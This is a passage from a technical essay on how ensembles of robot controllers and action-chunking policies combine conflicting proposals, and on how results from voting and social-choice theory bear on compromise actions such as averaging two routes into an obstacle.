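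Overrating also affects training. In ACE, the critic's training target includes the highest score among the five proposals in the next situation. If the five proposals are equally good and their scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is on average 0.12 too high, and the critic learns from it.

### Values on different scales

Averaging values makes sense only if both critics use the same scale. Suppose A's critic uses a scale ten times as large and rates left, brake and right at 100, 80 and 0. Averaging these with B's unchanged values gives 50, 44 and 5, so the car goes left, although the relative values of A's actions haven't changed.

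Rescaling each critic's scores to run from 0 to 1 fixes this case, since braking then gets 0.8 from both, but the result depends on which other actions are candidates. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, accelerating, which A rates at 0 and B at −90. B's rescaled scores become 0.9 for left, 0.98 for braking and 1 for right, because B's score of −90 compresses the other three into the top tenth of the range. Left now has the best average, 0.95 against 0.89 for braking, so adding an action that no sensible rule would choose has changed the decision.

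Critics that learned from the same reward, as in ACE-style ensembles, estimate the same quantity, so their scales should roughly agree. The problem is sharper in shared control, where one of the actors is a person who supplies a joystick command and no values at all. (The theory of voting deals with the general question of when one may add up different people's values.)

Hsieh and colleagues' network estimates the probability of success, which is an attractive common scale but gives every kind of failure the same score. In their labels, and in the rewards that Giridhar and colleagues use, an attempt that ends in a harmless stop counts the same as one that ends in a collision. A critic trained this way could not give braking an 8 and a crash a 0 unless the car eventually completed its trip after braking. Someone has to decide what a safe stop is worth and include that value in the training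 signal.

### Getting the third option onto the list

The candidates can come from several sources, each with its own gaps. Sampling from a policy trained on demonstrations gives realistic candidates, but Giridhar and colleagues concede that their planner can't select behaviour that the policy almost never produces. If no demonstrator ever braked, drawing more samples won't help. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) uses a network that outputs several candidates and their scores in one pass, which is faster than repeated sampling but has the same limit. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, take their candidates from the successive chunks that one policy has predicted for the same moment. A small network trained by reinforcement learning selects which one to carry out, whereas temporal ensembling would average them.

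Trying every action on a regular grid avoids that dependence when there are few commands. *DenseReward* (2026) has a simulated arm try 28 short movements from the same state, scores the view that results from each, and carries out the best. This method still needs a good scorer. Given the same 28 movements, two weaker scoring models often chose ones that kept the gripper far from the object. Grids also grow quickly with the number of commands. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated robot hands with at least 24 commands, where even two settings per command give more than 16 million combinations.

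Their solution is to learn a short list of K candidates for each situation. With Ψ_k(s) as the k-th candidate, the network minimises

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Psi_k(s)-a\rVert^2}{T}\right)$$

averaged over the demonstrated actions a. The loss is low when at least one candidate is close to the demonstrated action, so different candidates can cover different choices. In a small test, demonstrators first moved either right or up. Ordinary behavioural cloning learned to go diagonally, and the list contained both right and up. The constant T has to be in the right range. If it is large, all the candidates merge into the average. If it is very small, a candidate that never comes closest to any demonstration can end up anywhere, and the list includes actions that nobody took. Ordinary reinforcement learning then picks the highest-valued candidate. With lists of ten, this succeeded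 more often on three of four hand tasks than a method that chose continuous actions and had the same demonstrations. Dadashi and colleagues point out that the list may still omit the best action.

The simplest way to include braking is to add it to the list of candidate actions by hand, just as Rosenblatt's steering system used a fixed set of arcs. The critic must then also be trained on examples of braking, because an action that no actor proposes is likely to be rare in the recorded data, and the critic's scores are least reliable for rare actions. A developer can collect these examples by making the machine brake in some training runs, including runs in which steering would have worked.

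## Holding to a choice over time

A controller can avoid the midpoint at every step and still drive the vehicle into the obstacle. Suppose it independently draws −0.6 or +0.6 with equal probability at each of 20 steps. The average of the draws has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6/√20, about 0.13, so if the vehicle's sideways movement is proportional to its average steering, it goes nearly straight. A steady command of 0.42 in either direction has a value of about one half. The average gets that far from 0 only if at least 17 of the 20 draws have the same sign, which happens about once in 390 attempts.

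The odds improve if the controller keeps each draw for several steps.

| Steps for which each draw holds | Draws in 20 steps | Chance that the average steering reaches 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

These figures assume that the two commands stay equally likely wherever the vehicle is. Real actors respond to its position, so once it has drifted far enough left, actors that preferred right may start proposing left too. Flipping does the most harm when it starts close to the obstacle or when each actor keeps proposing the same side.

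Majority rules flip in the same way when the split is close. If two actors always go left, two always go right and the fifth switches between them, the fifth decides the majority, so the vote is no steadier than that one actor. Choosing by value has the same weakness. If a critic rates the two gaps equally except for a small random error at each step, the error determines which gap is chosen, and the choice can change from step to step.

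### Action chunks and temporal ensembling

A policy can hold to a choice by predicting a chunk of several actions at once, because a single draw then fixes all of them. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT, the policy that made chunks popular. ACT learned tasks such as slotting in a battery with 80 to 90% success from ten minutes of demonstrations.

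ACT also made temporal ensembling popular. The robot queries the policy at every step and carries out a weighted average of the overlapping predictions. *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) gives the weights as

$$w_i = \exp(-m \cdot i)$$

where i counts the predictions from the oldest, which has i = 0, and m sets how fast the weights fall. This smooths the small differences between one chunk and the next.

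Averaging overlapping action chunks works badly when the policy switches from one good action to another. Suppose ten chunks overlap and all give −0.6 until the policy switches, after which every new chunk gives +0.6. With equal weights, the average moves by 0.12 per step and takes ten steps to reach +0.6. For seven of those steps, the value of the averaged action is below one half. With ACT's weights and m = 0.1, this low-value period starts one step later and also lasts seven steps.

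Successive action chunks can follow different routes because a generative policy usually draws fresh noise for each one, and its input is often only the latest observation, which doesn't record the earlier choice. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that two consecutive chunks can both be valid continuations of the same past, and that switching between them can still produce a large jump. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of a chunk in progress that passes above an obstacle and a new chunk that passes below it. Jumping to the new chunk causes a very high acceleration, while interpolating between the two lowers the acceleration but gives poor actions.

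### What Physical Intelligence saw

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot policies, uses chunks of 50 actions that last one second. Computing a chunk takes about 0.11 seconds for a fixed robot and 0.14 for a mobile one, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. With its earlier models, the company had the robot finish each chunk and wait for the next one. The company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (Black et al., 2025) describes an attempt to keep the robot moving by using temporal ensembling to smooth the transitions between chunks, and calls the consequences "disastrous". The two versions of temporal ensembling that Black and colleagues tested ran at the normal delay, but with an extra 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of delay, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

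Conflicting routes may not have been the only cause. Late corrections can make a machine oscillate even if it has only one route to follow. The simulated tests offer a partial check, because temporal ensembling did poorly there even without delay. Black and colleagues attribute this to multimodality, which is plausible because their training data mixed six expert policies for each task. But the tasks involved throwing, catching and balancing, with random noise added to every action. An average that includes predictions from several steps ago would respond slowly to that noise, and the tests don't separate this effect from multimodality.

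### Generating a new chunk that agrees with the old one

Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues propose instead, computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Let H be the length of a chunk, d the number of steps the computation takes, and s the number of actions the robot carries out between one computation and the next. The first d actions of the new chunk will be out of date by the time it is ready, so the algorithm freezes them at the values the robot is already committed to. It then fills in the rest, as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture (inpainting).

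It does this while the policy is still turning noise into actions. At each step of that process, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and pushes the unfinished chunk towards agreement. The push has weight 1 for the first d actions and 0 for the last s, which lie beyond the end of the old chunk. For an action i in between, the weight is

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

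With H = 16, d = 4 and s = 5, this weight falls from 0.71 for the first of the middle actions to 0.01 for the last. The earlier actions therefore stay close to the old plan, while later ones can respond to new observations. When Black and colleagues used only the frozen actions to guide the new chunk, it could still switch to a different strategy.

The algorithm adjusts the sample while it is being generated, rather than averaging two finished chunks. If the old chunk went left, the algorithm pushes the sample left early on, while the policy's estimate is still between the two routes. The policy's own sampling then carries the sample to a left-hand action.

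In simulation, real-time chunking handled delay better than any alternative tested. Tests on a real two-armed robot covered six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, with ten attempts per task for each method and delay. With real-time chunking, the robot carried out the same movements 20% faster than when it paused between chunks. Throughput, the share of the task completed per unit of time, was the highest at every delay, significantly so with the extra 0.1 and 0.2 seconds of delay. Part of the gain came from removing the pauses, but the robot also finished tasks sooner when the pauses weren't counted. The pausing method doesn't average actions either, so these gains don't measure the harm done by compromise actions.

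### Choosing a sample that agrees with past decisions

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, get agreement by drawing many chunks and choosing one. At every step, the system draws a batch from the policy, 16 by default in their main tests, and prefers chunks that are close to the one it chose a step earlier. If a candidate proposes a(τ) for τ steps ahead and the earlier choice proposed b(τ) for the same moment, the score to minimise is

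$$L_B = \sum_{\tau} \rho^{\tau}\,\lVert a(\tau) - b(\tau)\rVert$$

where ρ reduces the weight of the more distant future. A second score favours candidates that resemble other draws from the policy and differ from the draws of an early, poorly trained version of it. The robot takes the chunk with the lowest total, carries out its first action and repeats the process.

If two routes are equally likely, all 16 draws miss the earlier route only about once in 65,000 decisions. If the policy now gives that route a probability of 10%, they all miss it 19% of the time, and the robot switches routes even though it selects for agreement with its earlier choice.

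Across seven simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues report that their selection method gave a relative gain of 32% over a policy that draws one new sample at every step. A gain of that size would raise a success rate of 50% to 66%. They also tried averaging each new chunk equally with the previous one, which did well on several tasks but lowered success on two. Combining selection with averaging gave the largest gain, 46%. That makes sense if the selected chunk usually follows the same route as the last one, because averaging then cancels noise without mixing routes.

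On a real robot that had to pick up a moving cup, the method succeeded twice as often as the alternatives, over 20 attempts each. However, it needs a lot of computation. Black and colleagues found that, with 16 samples, it took 2.3 times as long per decision as real-time chunking on their robot policy. It also did worse than real-time chunking in their simulated tasks.

### Averaging only the predictions that resemble each other

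Two other methods keep temporal ensembling but try to avoid mixing routes. *CogACT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) weights each past prediction by its similarity to the newest one. The weight is exp(α · similarity), where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

They set α to 0.1, which makes the weights nearly equal: an opposite prediction still gets 82% of the weight of an identical one. If the newest prediction is +0.6 and one older prediction is −0.6, the averaged command is 0.06, which has a value of about 0.002. For this pair, α would have to be about 0.9 for the command to reach a value of one half. *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (2026) compares codes for the robot's intended behaviour instead of its actions, which could distinguish two plans that begin with the same movement.

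*Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Taherin and colleagues, 2025) describes VOTE, a method that sorts the predictions into two groups. The first contains the newest prediction and those whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.5, and the second contains the rest. The robot carries out the average of the larger group, or of the second group if there is a tie. With eight predictions and a policy that has just switched from −0.6 to +0.6, the command stays at −0.6 for four steps and then jumps directly to +0.6.

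The rule can still produce a compromise, because it doesn't check whether the predictions that differ from the newest one are similar to each other. Suppose the newest prediction moves the hand straight down, two older ones move it left, and two move it right by the same distance. All four older predictions are at right angles to the newest, so they form the larger group, and their average is no movement.

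Lin and colleagues compared these rules on simulated versions of two robots. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Rule | Google robot, standard scenes | Google robot, varied scenes | WidowX arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest prediction only | 60.9 | 56.3 | 24.0 | 47.1 |
| ACT's temporal ensembling | 70.5 | 60.3 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| CogACT's similarity weights | 71.9 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 60.4 |
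| Equal weights | 72.1 | 59.6 | 53.2 | 61.6 |
| VOTE | 74.9 | 60.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging itself. Equal weights gained 14.5 points over using the newest prediction alone, and VOTE added another 2.9. CogACT's weights did slightly worse than equal ones, which is unsurprising because they are nearly equal. VOTE's lead over equal weights is largest on the WidowX arm, but that test had 24 attempts on each of four tasks, so the lead is about five attempts and could be chance. If these tasks had often made the policy switch between routes, equal weights should have done much worse.

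### Whether commitment explains the success of chunking

Action chunks are often said to succeed because they make the robot's behaviour consistent over time. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* by removing the consistency. They trained diffusion policies that computed a new chunk at every step. In one version, the robot always carried out the action that a chunk from a fixed number of steps earlier had predicted for the current step. In another, it picked the delay at random at every step. Successive actions then came from different chunks, so a policy that often switched between routes would have flipped between them, much like the controller that redraws its steering.

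The table shows success rates in percent on some of their simulated tasks, with the best delay or chunk length for each method. The method in the last column averages the predictions with equal weights, whereas ACT gives older predictions more weight.

| Tasks | New prediction at every step | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Average of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
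| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

Random delays trailed chunks by at most about three and a half points on any task and beat them by four on LIBERO-90. They matched or beat chunks on three tasks with a real arm, with 50 attempts per method. So committing to one chunk was not what made chunking work in these tests.

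Lazzati and colleagues give three other reasons. People pause, for instance when the hand reaches a drawer handle, and the policy can't infer from a single image of the hand there how long the pause has lasted. An observation from before the pause makes the timing easier to predict. Older observations also contain fewer of the robot's accumulated errors. Finally, a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier moments, so it behaves like an ensemble.

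They caution that the policies they trained showed little multimodality. Random delays are harmless if the chunks all follow the same route, so the experiment can't show what would happen when a policy has several good routes to choose from. It still weakens the case that the gains of methods such as Bidirectional Decoding come from avoiding switches between routes. Choosing a chunk that resembles the previous one also makes the robot's action depend on older observations, and that dependence alone helped in these tests.

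On Tool-Hang, averaging the predictions scored 42.2%, about 30 points below picking one at random, even though the policies seldom had distinct routes to choose from. The predictions may have disagreed about timing. If some have the arm wait for the gripper to close and others have it already moving, the average is a compromise that moves the arm slowly during the grasp. The researchers did not test this explanation.

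Consistency did matter at higher speeds. The main experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, and performance improved significantly when the robot executed five consecutive actions from the same chunk. Five actions at that rate take about a tenth of a second, far less than it takes to get round an obstacle. Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 actions per second, which may partly explain why mixing chunks went so badly there.

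### The cost of commitment

A robot that commits to a chunk of actions does not react to new events until the chunk ends. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on Push-T by adding random noise to the robot's actions under a policy called VQ-BeT. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Noise level | Carry out a whole chunk, then draw again | Draw again at every step | Bidirectional Decoding at every step |
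|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 45.3 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 29.5 | 31.7 |

Without noise, commitment raised scores by 15 points, and Bidirectional Decoding recovered about a third of that gain while still replanning at every step. With the most noise, commitment lowered scores by more than 16 points. A smaller experiment varied how many actions a policy carries out before replanning. Ten was best in a predictable setting, five with moderate noise and one with heavy noise, so no single number suits every task.

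With a switching threshold, the controller replans at every step but keeps its present side unless the other side looks better by some margin. Suppose the gaps are equally good, and the critic's estimate of the difference between them has an independent, normally distributed error at each step with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a margin, the controller changes sides on half of all steps. With a margin of 0.3, the probability that it changes sides is 0.13% at each step and under 3% over 20 steps.

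The drawback is that the vehicle sometimes stays with the worse gap. If the left-hand gap narrows and its value drops from 1.00 to 0.75, a vehicle already heading left carries on. If a cyclist enters the gap and the value drops to 0, the vehicle switches at once, provided it still has room to cross. An ensemble can do the same by switching only when four of five actors favour the other side, so that one actor whose output keeps changing sides does not determine every step. VOTE uses a similar threshold, changing the command only when more than half of the predictions agree with the newest. Lazzati and colleagues note that other researchers train a policy to set the length of its own chunks, or use a model that predicts the future to decide when to switch.

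### Buridan's principle

A threshold makes hesitation rarer but can't rule it out, because the difference between the two sides can lie almost exactly at the threshold. Lamport (1984) gives a general argument for this in *Buridan's Principle*, using the old problem of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The bales are at 0 and 1, and the ass starts at x. If it starts at 0 or 1, it stays there. If its position after t seconds is a continuous function of x, some starting points must leave it between the bales at that time, however large t is. So no continuous physical mechanism can guarantee a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time.

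This is the intermediate-value argument again, applied to the whole machine, including its memory and circuits. An idealized controller that jumps between −0.6 and +0.6 escapes the argument, but the hardware that compares two voltages to determine which is larger does not. A default, such as always braking when undecided, doesn't help either, because the machine then has to decide whether it is undecided. Randomness doesn't guarantee a decision. Lamport grants that random vibrations stop anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but he argues that if the ball is placed at random, the vibrations are as likely to hold it up as to tip it over, so a machine can still end up undecided by accident.

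The practical risk of remaining undecided can still be tiny. Computers face the same problem when an outside signal arrives at an arbitrary moment, and a circuit that should settle at 0 or 5 volts can hover at 2.5. Engineers allow extra time for the circuit to settle, because in a well-designed circuit the chance that it is still unsettled falls exponentially. If that chance halved every 10 milliseconds, it would fall to about one in a billion after 300 milliseconds. A robot is far more likely to fail by flipping between routes because of noisy proposals.

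Lamport mentions that one can sometimes remove the choice, as when a person who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each. This is the averaging rule, and it works for ice cream because a mixture is also good. He also discusses a driver who must pass a tree in the middle of the road on the left or the right. If the driver keeps up speed, the car will hit the tree from some starting positions. If the driver instead slows down according to how close the car would come to the tree, it always stops in time. The driver might then sit there undecided, possibly for a long time, but getting stuck is much less likely than hitting the tree at full speed would have been.

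## The same problem in the theory of voting

A committee choosing a tax rate or a budget faces much the same problem as an ensemble of controllers. Its members prefer different points on a line, and it must combine their preferences into one number. If we treat each controller as a voter and each possible command as an option, theorems about committees also apply to controllers. Some give conditions under which a middle option is a good choice, and others show that no rule has every property a designer might want.

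### One peak per voter

A voter has a single-peaked preference if it has one favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences about speed on an open road are plausibly single-peaked. Suppose five actors want a car to travel at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 80 kilometres per hour. In a head-to-head vote, the median, 50, beats any higher speed because the actors at 40, 45 and 50 prefer it, and it beats any lower speed because the actors at 50, 55 and 80 prefer it.

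The same argument works for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. This result is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which a committee of n members votes on motions along a horizontal axis, and the median is the (n + 1)/2th of the members' favourites in order. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option head to head a Condorcet winner.

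The mean, 54, is a reasonable compromise here too. Raising the speed from any point between 40 and 80 is worse for the actor at 40, and lowering it is worse for the actor at 80, so no other speed is better for everyone.

However, a single voter can move the mean by exaggerating. If the actor at 80 claims to want 110, the mean rises from 54 to 60, and if it claims 210, the mean is exactly 80. In general, when the other n − 1 reports add up to S, a voter who wants a mean of t can get it by reporting nt − S. The median stays at 50 if the same actor claims any value above 50, and a claim below 50 would only lower it, moving it further from 80. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Black was also the first to show that the median is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting.

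Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules have this property when each voter reports only its favourite option. One kind of rule adds fixed ballots to the voters' reports, fewer than there are voters, and takes the median of them all. Moulin proved that a rule must have this form, which the mean does not, if it is strategy-proof, treats voters alike and is efficient (it never picks an option when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody).

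A designer can change the voting rule by moving the fixed ballots. With five voters and four fixed ballots, putting two at each end of the range gives the ordinary median, and putting all four at the lowest speed gives the slowest request. Putting all four at 45 makes 45 the default, which the car leaves only if all five actors request a higher speed or all five request a lower one. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves versions of Moulin's results for any subset of the line, so they also cover a controller that chooses from a fixed list of steering arcs.

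Separate training gives programs no incentive to exaggerate, though a faulty actor shifts the mean just as a dishonest one does. People do have an incentive when they share control with a robot. If the system gives each a weight of 0.5, a driver who wants to steer at 0.3 while the robot steers at 0 can get 0.3 by pushing the joystick to 0.6.

### Two peaks per voter

Now suppose two posts stand ahead, leaving left, middle and right gaps at −0.6, 0 and 0.6. Hitting a post has a value of 0. Three actors each see one gap as blocked, but they disagree about which one.

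| | Left gap | Middle gap | Right gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Every voter has two peaks with a valley between them, and there is no Condorcet winner because voters 1 and 3 prefer left to middle, voters 1 and 2 prefer middle to right, and voters 2 and 3 prefer right to left. A controller that kept its present command until a majority preferred another would cycle from left to right to middle and back to left, although nothing in the situation had changed. If the controller instead compared two gaps and then compared the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons would determine the result.

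Smith (2007) gives a short proof in *Black's Singlepeakedness theorem, Condorcet Voting Methods, and "Median voters"* that such a cycle can't occur when every voter has single-peaked preferences. Among the three gaps, voters 1 and 2 have single-peaked rankings, but voter 3 ranks the middle gap last, which is enough to cause the cycle here.

The median of the three favourites is the middle gap, which loses to the left one by two votes to one. The median can do worse when the sound actors split evenly around a single obstacle, because a faulty actor that steers straight ahead then becomes the median. Its command lies in the valley of every sound actor's preferences and loses to either gap.

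Any preference between two options is single-peaked, so a majority vote between "left" and "right" cannot produce a cycle. This is one reason to group proposals before counting them, but cycles become possible when there are three groups.

Machines with several commands have a further problem, because the median voter theorem doesn't extend to more than one dimension. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the votes to replace it. This doesn't support averaging actions, because the mean voter is someone whose preferences are the average of everybody's. In the obstacle example, averaging the actors' value functions gives a function that still peaks at the two gaps, so the mean voter would go left or right, not straight ahead.

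### Rules that change smoothly

A designer might want the chosen action to change continuously with the proposals, the rule to treat all actors alike, and the machine to carry out any action that all actors propose. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences: The Case of a Continuum of Agents* (1994) formalizes these conditions as continuity, anonymity and respect of unanimity. The mean satisfies all three on a line, but no rule does on a circle of directions. This result goes back to Chichilnisky's *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (1980), where the points on the circle stand for voters' preferences.

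One can prove it by counting turns. Suppose there are two actors, and actor 1's proposal turns once around the circle while actor 2's stays at 0°. The output changes continuously and ends where it began, so it makes a whole number of turns, k. Because the rule treats the actors alike, the output also makes k turns if actor 2's proposal turns while actor 1's stays at 0°. If one proposal turns and then the other, the output therefore makes 2k turns. One can gradually deform this movement into one in which both proposals turn together, always in agreement. A whole number can't change gradually, so the output still makes 2k turns. But unanimity requires the output to follow the shared proposal, which turns once, and no whole number k satisfies 2k = 1. With n actors the condition is nk = 1, which is impossible for any n above 1.

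The usual average of two headings, the midpoint of the shorter arc between them, jumps as the headings pass through opposite directions. If one actor proposes 0°, the average is 89.5° when the other proposes 179° and −89.5° when it proposes 181°.

Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, generalise the result. A rule with the three properties exists if and only if the space is contractible, meaning it can be shrunk continuously to a point without leaving the space. A line segment is contractible, but a circle isn't. They describe this condition as a generalisation of single-peakedness and similar conditions. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* shows that the space of strictly quasi-concave preferences is contractible. Weinberger (2001), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, confirmed the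 result for connected spaces that meet a certain finiteness condition, and found some non-contractible spaces that don't meet it but do have such rules.

The theorem also covers obstacle avoidance when the good actions form a ring. A drone that meets a balloon can pass above it, below it or on either side, so its good commands surround the one that flies straight at the balloon. Any continuous rule that treats the actors alike and respects unanimity must choose a command outside the ring for some set of good proposals. The mean does so when two actors propose passing on opposite sides.

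Because two separate gaps don't form a connected set of good actions, a rule can satisfy all three conditions and always choose an action in one of the gaps. One such rule takes the mean of the right-hand proposals if there are any, and otherwise the mean of all proposals. It is a poor rule for other reasons, since one actor can overrule everyone else. It also doesn't solve the problem of continuous steering, because an actor that switches from the left-hand gap to the right-hand one has to jump between them itself.

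### What each remedy gives up

The remedies for compromise actions correspond to voting rules. Drawing one proposal at random is random dictatorship, and picking the densest cluster is close to plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-choice votes wins. Choosing the action with the best average value is the utilitarian rule. The table shows what happens when 40% of the actors propose −0.6 and 60% propose 0.6.

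| Rule | Voting counterpart | What the 40% get | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averaging the reports | Command moves from 0.6 to 0.12 | Staying among the good actions |
| Random draw | Random dictatorship | Left in 40% of draws | A predictable action |
| Densest cluster | Plurality | Nothing, unless the others split | Continuity |
| Best average value | Utilitarian choice | Left, if they have more at stake in total | Continuity |
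| One fixed actor | Dictatorship | Everything or nothing | Equal treatment |
| Finishing an action chunk | None | Whatever the earlier choice gave them | Unanimity, until the chunk ends |

Choosing a direction at random avoids Chichilnisky's theorem because the rule then outputs a probability distribution, and the set of all distributions over a circle is convex. The probabilities can therefore change smoothly even though each draw gives a single direction.

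Under plurality, a minority can win if the majority splits its vote. If 40% of the actors vote to go left, 30% to go right and 30% to brake, the machine goes left. The utilitarian rule takes into account how strongly each actor prefers an action. If four actors prefer left and six prefer right, the machine goes left when each of the four would lose more than 1.5 times as much from going right as each of the six would lose from going left.

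Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the main result on random draws. Without chance, a strategy-proof rule must either make somebody a dictator or limit the outcome to a fixed pair of options. Black and Moulin escape this by allowing only single-peaked preferences. Gibbard asked whether chance offers a better way out when voters may rank the options in any order. One of his example rules draws one voter's ballot at random and chooses its top option. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner gets the option it ranks first. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

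Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of schemes that either depend on only one voter's ballot or confine the outcome to two options. If there are at least three options and the scheme never picks one that everybody ranks below another, it must be a random mixture of dictatorships. He called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for communities to decide. His objection appears in his proof that, unless one voter is certain to be drawn, they fail a stricter test, which requires that no other lottery be better for everyone. He constructs a compromise that everyone prefers to the draw, much as braking was better for both actors than a coin flip between the gaps. A random draw therefore avoids compromises that are bad for everyone, but it also misses good ones.

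Gibbard's theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent between two options, but actors often are, for instance when both gaps look equally good. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to voters who may be indifferent is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

The utilitarian rule avoids these difficulties by using more information, but Epstein and Segal (1992) note in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that it needs the members' values to be in comparable units.

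### Lotteries and midpoints

Choosing between two actions by coin flip affects the members differently from taking the midpoint of the two. Suppose members A and B can each use either gap, and each has a slight preference.

| | Left | Right | Fair coin | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value for B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

On a plot of A's value against B's, left is the point (1, 0.8) and right is (0.8, 1). A lottery that goes left with probability p gives each member p times its value for left plus (1 − p) times its value for right, so every lottery lies on the straight line between the two points. The midpoint action can lie anywhere on the plot. For example, two members might prefer speeds of 40 and 60, with each member's value falling with the square of the distance from its favourite, from 1 at that speed to 0 at the other member's. Driving at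 50 then gives both members 0.75, while a coin flip between 40 and 60 gives them 0.5 on average. In the obstacle example, the midpoint gives both members 0.

An option is Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. When an action m is worse than a lottery ℓ for every member, then for any positive weights w_i

$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\ell) \;>\; \sum_i w_i\,U_i(m)$$

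because every term on the left is larger than the matching term on the right. So m doesn't maximise any positively weighted sum of the members' values. This holds even if no definite action beats m for both members. If left is worth (1, 0), right (0, 1) and the midpoint (0.4, 0.4), neither gap is better for both, but the coin flip gives (0.5, 0.5). Whatever the weights, the gap that the more heavily weighted member prefers also scores higher than the midpoint.

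The weighted sum matters because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Epstein and Segal state it, suppose that the members and the group all follow the axioms of expected utility, which require an agent to rank lotteries by their average value. Suppose also that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever the first is at least as good for every member and better for some. Then the group's goal must be a weighted sum of the members' values, with positive weights. An ensemble that drives into the obstacle is therefore not a single agent whose goal combines its members' goals in this way. One could still describe it as a single agent with some other goal, such as keeping the wheels straight, but none of its members has that goal.

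Averaging can also make an ensemble behave as one such agent. If each member's value falls with the square of the distance from its proposal, the sum of the values is highest at the mean of the proposals, just as the mean minimizes squared error in training. That assumption is plausible for small corrections within one gap, but false when the proposals lie on opposite sides of an obstacle.

### Strictly preferring a coin flip

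A lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed the best of them. An agent that follows expected utility may therefore be indifferent between going left, going right and flipping a coin, but it can't prefer the coin to both. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to this as a principle for social decisions. In the example, as Epstein and Segal set it out, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or flip a coin to decide who gets it. If it is indifferent between giving the good to A and giving it to B, the expected-utility axioms imply that it is also indifferent between either of these and the coin flip, but many people think the coin flip is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

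Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, defends a rule that can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who axiomatised expected utility.) The rule takes each member's expected utility and then the geometric mean across members, which for two equally weighted members is the square root of the product. In the table above, left and right each score √0.8, about 0.894, and the fair coin scores 0.9.

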